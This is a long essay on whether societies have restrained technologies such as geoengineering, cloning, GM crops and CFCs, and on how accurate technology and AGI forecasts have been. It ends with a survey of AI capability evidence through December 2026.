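In its summary of the three cases, AI Impacts puts most weight on social norms. If Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would have risked much more than a fine, because doctors and regulators might have refused to work with it again. An oil executive who secretly paid for aircraft to spray the stratosphere would look like a villain. Norms seem to work best when combined with enforceable rules, because most people can recognize a broken rule even if they know nothing about the technology.

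Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young, because politicians and the public look to them to judge what is acceptable. Scientists also work across borders, so a taboo among them can hold back research almost everywhere. Norms about building things tend to be local, which is why France has many reactors and Italy has none. A scientific field can be small enough, though, for one famous member to change its norms, as Crutzen did.

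Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts can't tell how much such events create opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example. Probably both happen. Germany had a strong antinuclear movement before Fukushima, but its government changed course only after the accident.

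The biggest doubt raised in the summary is about who could have captured the benefits. Society gave up hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but any one company or government may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion. According to Heninger's case study, an earlier vaccine would probably have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions more. The summary describes this as less certain, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly and the company might have sold the same doses two months sooner. If so, these cases show that people often fail to pursue things that would benefit everyone a little, which economists would expect anyway. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can resist a technology that would make its owner rich.

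### Paths untaken

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, casts a much wider net. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he separates technologies that arrived late from those that people abandoned. He gives six causes of delay:

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | People wove cloth for 5,000 years before the flying shuttle of 1733 |
| Doubt about the law | English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
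| Local tastes | American drivers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government policy | Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years |
| Political infighting | Rivalries slowed India's nuclear weapons program |
| Earlier technical choices | Computers suited to other kinds of AI may have held back neural networks for decades |

Only the Japanese example is clearly a case of restraint. Nobody refused to invent the flying shuttle, and electric cars probably lost more because of their heavy batteries than because of their image. But the other examples still count against the idea that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites. The flying shuttle is a simple device that weavers could have used thousands of years earlier.

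Maas's examples of abandoned technologies are more relevant. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered "death dust" over an enemy. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. Maas thinks concern about risk or treaties mattered in some cases, while others ended because of cost, bureaucratic quarrels or a belief that the idea wouldn't work. For example, a committee cancelled the Soviet Union's planned computer network, which might have become an early internet.

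He argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and pay little attention to those that were never built. When a government turns down a powerful technology, historians may later assume it would never have worked. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI projects, finds a similar gap in research on responsible AI, which rarely covers systems that developers dropped before release.

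This is a good point, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further analysis. He chose them because they seemed to end in delay or restraint, so the list can't show how common restraint is. If all 160 were cases of restraint, they would be the norm among 200 equally tempting technologies but only 1% of 16,000. Barnett and colleagues' list of failed attempts at restraint has the same problem.

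A list chosen this way can still refute a claim about all technologies. Barnett and colleagues say that nobody can forgo a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages, so a single counterexample would prove them wrong. None of the examples in Maas's essay is clearly such a counterexample. Teller's bomb was enormous, but a country that already had hydrogen bombs would have gained little from it.

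### How much protest matters

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, asked in his book *The Coming Wave* whether people had ever said no to a technology like AI. He answered that new technologies spread by default, and that attempts to stop them fail in the long run. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied with a set of cases in which protest may have helped to restrain a technology. He estimated how far the protests raised the chance of each outcome, in percentage points:

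| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's geoengineering experiment cancelled | 30–60 |
| A British geoengineering experiment cancelled | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
| President Reagan moves toward a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Britain adopts specific emissions cuts in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
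| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

An effect of 20 points could mean, for example, that Germany had a 60% chance of closing its reactors with the protests and a 40% chance without them. Harrison first defined the effect as 100% minus the chance without protests, which in this example would be 60 points. That definition assumed Germany was certain to close its reactors once people protested, which doesn't follow from the fact that it did close them. Harrison changed the definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out the mistake.

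The figures are educated guesses. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, and he says he has taken part in AI protests himself. He looked for cases where protest might have worked, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often protests fail.

The Harvard experiment shows why he gives protest so much credit in some cases. In 2021 the researchers planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would not have released any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, published a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. About a month later, an advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. The British team, by contrast, postponed its experiment partly because some of its engineers had applied for a related patent, and it did so before the main protest letter appeared. Both projects belonged to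 universities, which probably care more about their reputations than a company with billions of dollars at stake does.

Genetically modified crops are a better test, because companies stood to make a lot of money from them. Between 1998 and 2003 the biotechnology industry spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States, and the seed company Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. Public opinion in Europe still turned against the crops within about three years, even though they hadn't caused a disaster. By 1999 European governments had in effect stopped approving new ones. European farmers now grow about 0.1 million hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

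This shows that voters can defeat a determined industry. But the companies had already developed the genetically modified crops, and farmers outside Europe went on planting them. Europe also imports many products made from such crops, so it still gets some of the benefits.

### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view. To clone an animal, scientists replace an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. If the egg develops into an embryo, they can transfer it to a surrogate mother. Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, after 277 attempts.

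Cloning could probably produce a healthy human baby, though nobody has shown that it can. In 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo (Clonell Therapeutics, *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?*, 2026). Clonell, a South Korean company, wants to use cells from cloned embryos to treat disease, which it distinguishes from *reproductive* cloning, the creation of a child. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned two monkeys after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogates. Anyone who tried to clone a person today would have to expect many miscarriages and perhaps some very sick children.

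Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, and dozens of other countries have banned it. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on governments to prohibit human cloning, but its declaration isn't binding. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although several states ban it, so the law can't be the only reason there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby anywhere. Most people also find the idea repugnant, and a doctor who tried it would probably never work again.

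Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning offers no quick advantage. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least 20 years for the children to grow up, and some of them might choose other careers, such as music. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, which is too short to show that people will resist it forever.

They are right about the time, because the 30 years since Dolly without a cloned baby rule out a strong yearly pressure toward cloning, but not a weak one that could eventually lead to a cloned baby. Suppose the chance of somebody producing one were the same every year. If it were 10%, the probability of getting through those 30 years without a cloned baby would be only 4%. If it were 2%, that probability would be about 55%, but a cloned baby would still be almost certain to arrive eventually.

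The point about speed is less complete, because it considers only advantages to countries. A rich man who wanted a copy of himself, or parents who had lost a child, could have a clone within nine months of a successful embryo transfer, and nothing else would be a close substitute. There may be few such people, but it would take only one to produce a clone, and many fertility clinics have some of the necessary skills. Apparently no one has done it, which suggests that moral revulsion can restrain private people as well as governments, at least when demand is low.

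The editing of human embryos shows how fragile this kind of restraint can be. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He was widely condemned and spent three years in prison. Few people, if any, have openly followed him. But at least two American startups now work on editing embryos, and in NPR's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026), the head of one says it may be time to reconsider the ban. She wants to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's, a more sympathetic purpose than copying oneself. Japan, by contrast, passed a law in July 2026 that adds criminal penalties to its existing ban from July 2027, according to UA.News' *Японія запровадить покарання за репродуктивне редагування геному*.

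### Attempts that failed

Governments have often tried to hold back a technology and failed. Barnett and colleagues cite the censorship of printing, Britain's ban on exporting machinery and America's controls on encryption. In each case, people could carry the technology across a border in a trunk or in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized its designs, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build a mill in Rhode Island. Britain kept restrictions on machinery exports until 1843, long after its rivals had working factories.

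In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a license. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials decode private messages. But programmers abroad could write encryption software too, and Americans who wanted to export a program could print its code in a book, which the rules didn't cover. Companies also needed encryption to sell things over the internet. The government was trying to restrict something that people wanted immediately and could copy for free.

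Suleyman gives two older examples. He says that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and that imperial China refused British manufactures, but that both eventually had to give in. The Ottoman date is somewhat misleading, since Jewish printers were working in Constantinople by the 1490s. Printing in Turkish began in the 1720s, nearly 300 years after Gutenberg. Suleyman counts this as a failure of restraint, and in the long run it was. But as Harrison points out, a long run can last a year or 300 years, and the Ottoman restraint lasted about twelve generations.

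### What made restraint last

The table compares the main cases by the features that might explain their outcomes. The entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Who could go ahead | Easy to detect? | Private gain | Substitute | Moral revulsion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries | Yes | Modest, slow | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | Some | Not deployed, but research is growing |
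| Covid challenge trials | A few companies, with approval | Yes | Uncertain | Ordinary trials | Some | Delayed |
| Human cloning | Many laboratories | Not at first | Small for most | Other fertility treatment | Strong | No confirmed birth |
| Modified crops in Europe | A few seed companies, many farmers | Yes | Fairly large, quick | Ordinary crops | Strong | Rare in Europe, common elsewhere |
| CFCs | A few chemical companies | Yes | Shrinking | Other chemicals | Little | Almost entirely phased out |
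| Textile machinery | Anyone with the designs and some money | Machines yes, designs no | Large, quick | Hand labor, much worse | Little | Restraint failed |
| Strong encryption | Anyone with a computer | No | Large, quick | None | Little | Restraint failed |

Restraint failed where the gain was large and quick, the substitutes were poor and few people thought the technology was wrong. This pattern supports Barnett and colleagues' argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favors a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, concedes that the precedents for restraint often involve technologies with modest short-term benefits. But these features tend to occur together, so seven cases can't show which matters most. Nobody has a clear example of a technology that offered its owner a huge, immediate advantage and also horrified almost everyone.

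The number of people who could develop a technology seems to matter less than one might expect. Many laboratories could attempt human cloning, yet restraint has held because hardly any want to. Having few actors helps most when each is tempted to go ahead, because inspectors have fewer places to watch. Maas adds that it was easier for a country or company to hold back alone if a project would take a long time to pay off and earn nothing along the way, or if a single institution controlled it and could cancel it.

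CFCs are the best example of a whole industry giving up a profitable product. American environmental groups publicized the threat to the ozone layer in the 1970s, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 alarmed governments worldwide. Two years later they signed a treaty requiring deep cuts. Harrison cites an estimate that the treaty would have brought the United States $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had obeyed it. The chemical company DuPont also realized that it could profit from selling replacements. Governments and companies therefore had selfish reasons to stop, so the agreement is a poor guide to cases where they don't.

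It also helps explain why the phase-out has lasted. Once refrigerators ran on other chemicals, hardly anyone had a reason to bring CFCs back. Abandonment seems most likely to last when people stop wanting the technology. But some people still want human cloning and geoengineering, and that demand may grow as cloning gets safer or the planet gets hotter.

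## How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have taken whole collections of old forecasts and scored every one they could check. The share of technology forecasts that came true ranges from 14% to 76% across these studies, and much of that spread comes from different definitions of "came true."

### Scoring old forecasts

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry rate each prediction on a five-point scale. He counted about 45% as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "okay" (a good prediction that had come true). The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout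 business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they presumably put the main 100 above 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

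About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that by 1967 computers had already been getting better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could follow the trend. That is encouraging for people who forecast AI from trends in computing power, but to forecast AGI they also have to assume that more computing power will give machines abilities no machine has had before. That is a bigger step than putting computers in more offices.

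*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them larger errors, such as nine years in either direction for a 30-year forecast.

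Fye and colleagues checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A follow-up study of 1,055 forecasts also found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones and that extrapolating numerical trends worked better than asking for opinions. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most, as were those about robots, though they couldn't explain why.

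A later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), casts some doubt on how quickly accuracy declines. It applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded (37%). Across all subjects, including population and the economy, the success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 37% for those of more than 20 years. The foundation that paid for the study chose the source documents partly for their rigor, which may be why the long forecasts did so much better than 14%.

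To judge the 37% success rate, Mullins calculated how often random guesses would succeed. The calculation assumes that a forecast is equally likely to look any number of years ahead from 1 to 36, and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. A forecast of *t* years counts as correct if the event falls within a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years. For a 20-year forecast, the window is 13 of the 59 years, so a random guess has a 22% chance of success. The average over all forecast lengths is 21%.

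In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) finds this comparison unconvincing. It assumes the event is certain to happen within the 59 years. If only half of predicted events ever happened, a random date would be right about 10% of the time. But anyone can beat a random guess by predicting easy things, such as that the world's population will grow. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and a 50% hit rate is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence but terrible for someone who claimed 90%.

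The best results come from forecasts of military technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions for 2020 that five authors had made in the 1990s, one of them in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical things, such as vehicles and guns, averaged 0.65.

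These scores are high partly because the scoring rule was generous. A prediction counted as true if anyone in the world had built and tested a working system by 2020, even if no army used it widely or it arrived fifteen years early. Kott and Perconti also ignored the forecasters' caveats, so they treated "might be possible if research goes well" as "will be available". They didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, though they admit that missing these is just as serious a failure.

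| Study | Technology forecasts scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Judges rated it a good prediction that came true | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310, of various lengths | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128, at least ten years ahead | Same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Somebody had a tested system by then | 76% |

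It seems easier to predict that a technology will exist than to predict when it will arrive or how it will affect society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, studied predictions by Americans and found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did hardly any better than other people. So even forecasters who have been good at predicting what people will build deserve less trust when they predict mass unemployment or an age of plenty.

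### Whether it ever came

For the claim that somebody will build AGI some day, the date doesn't matter, but most studies score forecasts by their dates.

Mullins also recorded whether each event had happened at all. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, which covered all subjects, 152 (36%) came true on time. The counts in the report imply that at least 84 more came true by 2018, but much earlier or later than predicted, bringing the total to at least 236 (56%).

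By 2018, only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's data had come true, compared with 52 of the 78 based on numerical trends. Fye and colleagues had concluded that experts are best at predicting *if* something will happen, while trends are best for predicting *when*. Mullins's figures don't support the part about experts, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so their low success rate may reflect that report more than experts in general.

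Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. That finding is doubtful for long-term forecasts, because nobody can calculate the error for an event that hasn't happened yet. For example, a 1980 forecast that a technology would arrive by 2000 was at least 18 years too early if the technology still didn't exist in 2018. Mullins had to leave such forecasts out of the average error, which makes forecasters look less over-optimistic than they were.

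Japan has unusually good records on whether predictions come true. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since around 1970, asking about specific advances over the next 30 years. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports how many of these advances had arrived about 20 years after each of the first five surveys. The share that had fully arrived fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. The share that had at least partly arrived was 64% for the first and 68% for the fifth.

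The difference between "fully" and "partly" could matter a great deal for AGI. A machine that could do most office work but couldn't learn a new job on its own might count as a partial success in a survey like Japan's. It would disappoint an investor who had paid for a complete replacement for human workers, but it would still be a large change for the people whose work it could do.

None of these studies can show that a prediction will never come true, and a missed date doesn't show why the technology failed to appear. Nobody has made a person hibernate for months, probably because it is very hard. Nuclear explosives can dig holes, but AI Impacts lists them as a possible case of people choosing not to use a technology. Albright's judges could mark both predictions wrong without deciding why they failed.

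### Errors in both directions

The nuclear forecasts of the 1970s were far too high, but forecasts of solar power have been far too low. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 2,000 gigawatts.

The projection implied growth of 12% a year, while actual growth up to 2016 was about 40% a year. The agency made similar errors for years afterward, because its main scenarios often showed annual solar installations barely rising. It defends these scenarios as showing where existing policies would lead, which is different from a forecast. But governments and investors often used them as forecasts, and the falling price of solar panels was widely known.

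Forecasters failed to predict that nuclear power's rapid growth would stop, and they wrongly expected solar power's growth to slow down. A rule such as "exponential growth always ends sooner than people expect" would have improved the reactor forecasts but made the solar forecasts even worse. The state of the technology was a better guide. Reactors were getting more expensive in several countries by the early 1970s, while solar panels were getting cheaper as factories made more of them.

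Theodore Modis's S-curve put the ceiling for internet use at 72%, which was also too low. However, Fisher and Severini note that he called the estimate notional and recognized that later data could change the curve.

The usual formula for an S-curve explains why its ceiling is so hard to estimate:

*N*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *M* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when growth reaches half of the ceiling. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost the same as *M* exp(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), a plain exponential. Two curves with the same *k* therefore look identical at first if one has a ceiling ten times as high and reaches its halfway point ln(10)/*k* later. With growth of about 40% a year, that delay is roughly seven years.

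So early data can't settle the argument between Kurzweil and Modis. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Modis had the opposite difficulty with the internet, because a slowdown can be a pause rather than the top of the curve. Internet growth slowed, then resumed as connections got cheaper and people bought smartphones.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

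Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A 1964 report from RAND, an American research organization, expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser cites this as a prediction too vague to score, since nobody can say whether a chess computer has a high IQ.

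By 1985 machines could do very little of the work people do, and AI research had already had one slump. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had achieved much less than its researchers had promised, and Britain cut most of its funding for AI. American funding fell too. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but companies found them expensive to maintain, and a second slump followed.

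Simon and Newell's chess prediction did come true, but 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Their mistake about the date offers little support to people who think AGI will never arrive, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone's predicted date for it.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. A forecast of about 20 years is convenient for the forecaster because it is soon enough to interest a funder but distant enough that few people will hold the forecaster accountable for it.

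Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column as marking experts, and they agreed with the correction. The error doesn't affect the clustering around twenty years, which still suggests that many of these dates had little to do with evidence.

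Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it. In August of that year, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported the results of a contest he had commissioned, in which skilled forecasters predicted how well AI would do on several tests. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. A Google system scored 50.3% that June, about three years earlier than they had predicted. But they overestimated how quickly AI would become better at resisting deliberately misleading images.

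A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

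| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000 if the outcomes were independent, but the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. It is therefore fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake in underestimating how quickly language models would improve.

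The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. These forecasters weren't generally skeptical of new technology, since they overestimated progress in building industrial plants while underestimating progress in AI.

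Individual forecasters did no better over the 38 questions as a whole than either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow changes. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so we can't use it to judge whose long-range views to trust.

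AI researchers' forecasts have also changed quickly. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. But when researchers were asked in 2023 about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same question, the date was 2116. The 69-year gap between the two answers is a strong reason not to rely on either date.

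Predictions only one year ahead go wrong too. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. According to its *Predictions* (2026), 31 of the 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024 were right, 8 partly right and 20 wrong. Of the ten made in 2025, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The report says that most of these were about unusual events and that predicting no unusual events would have scored better.

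Hit rates are therefore a poor way to compare people. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Luu gave Ray Kurzweil 7%, while Kurzweil gave his own predictions for 2009 86%. Luu and Kurzweil may have counted different predictions, and Kurzweil had an obvious reason to grade himself generously.

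### From a base rate to a forecast

A forecaster can start with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The share of those cases in which the event happened is the base rate, which she then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. For AGI, she might start at 45% if her reference class is all the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list, or at 80% if it is only those in computers and communication.

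It is harder to start when the event has never happened. A base rate of zero would imply that AGI is impossible, which doesn't follow from its not existing yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a solution in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The formula assumes that, before the first trial, every frequency from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Suppose each year is one trial, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2026 there had been 70 trials and, on a strict definition, no AGI. The formula then gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(70 + 2), or 1.4%, for the next year.

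For the next ten years, one multiplies the chances of failing each time:

(71/72) × (72/73) × … × (80/81) = 71/81 = 88%.

That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. But the formula doesn't require a trial to be a year or the trials to begin in 1956. Each row below uses Laplace's rule with a different choice.

| One trial is | Trials without AGI | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
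| A decade since 1956 | 7 | 11% |
| A year since 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| A year since 2012, when neural networks took off | 14 | 40% |
| As much research as the field did in its first year, if research grows by 10% a year | About 7,900 | 61% |

Dividing time into years rather than decades makes little difference. Changing the starting date matters much more, because it discards decades of failure. Counting research instead of time raises the chance the most, because at 10% growth the next ten years would contain about 1.6 times as much research as the previous 70. This choice is defensible because a year of work on AI by thousands of people is more likely to succeed than a year of work by a few dozen. But it assumes that each unit of research is equally promising, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

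Laplace's rule also gives implausible answers when there have been few trials. In 1956, before the first trial, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, a more optimistic forecast than even Simon's.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also commissioned Mullins's study, tried to fix this. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money, so a brilliant but very expensive machine wouldn't count. His approach replaces Laplace's starting assumption with a chance *f* of success in the first trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

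1/(1/*f* + *n*).

With *f* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson looked for a more sensible value in several reference classes, including ambitious research goals that serious scientists thought they could reach within decades, and famous mathematical conjectures, which have historically been solved at a rate of roughly 0.6% a year. He settled on about 1/300 for one-year trials. After 70 years of failure, that gives a probability of 1/370, or 0.27%, for the next year and about 2.6% for the next ten.

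Davidson also counted trials by the number of researchers and by the amount of computing power. Both were growing quickly, so these counts gave higher chances. Combining the approaches, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and at about 20% by 2100. His method can't produce a chance close to 100%, because it starts from a low chance and lowers it further for each year that passes without AGI.

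Davidson deliberately left out almost everything people knew about how well AI systems worked, so his figures were a starting point for someone who knew only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI. A forecaster has to update them with the evidence since then. If the progress since 2021 was five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 8:92 to 40:92, and Davidson's 8% becomes 30%. If it was twenty times as likely, 8% becomes 63%. Nobody can measure that ratio directly, so two people who accept the same base rate can still reach very different probabilities.

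## What AI progress up to December 2026 shows

There is now far more evidence about how well AI systems work than when Davidson made his estimate in 2021, and much of the most important evidence dates from the second half of 2026.

### Mathematics and software

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter.

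This was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided Claude part of the time, so the proof doesn't show that a machine can run a research program alone. AGI would also have to do work that no computer can check, and the evidence that AI can do such work is more mixed.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the software tasks they can finish, based on the time a human programmer would need. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that time horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (which powered the original ChatGPT) to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or roughly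 seventeenfold growth a year.

METR's twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

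Lee points out that the test tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have a right answer, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the task is, and colleagues may disagree about whether she did it well. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed one popular test. Models have improved since then.

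AI was also weak at improving work that people had already polished. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and the models' best further gain was about 1.5%. This test also predates the current models.

### The research OpenAI hands to its agents

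AI companies' own research is a better test than a benchmark, because the tasks are real and nobody chose them to be easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents finished, without help, the tasks its researchers gave them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

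The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. This table adds two figures from a Russian report on the study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
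| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Agents did best at watching or explaining things, and worst at building systems that other people rely on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

An agent with a 46% success rate is still far from replacing a researcher. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row and the successes are independent, the agent will complete all five without help only about 2% of the time. It can still be very useful if a person catches its failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024.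 The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

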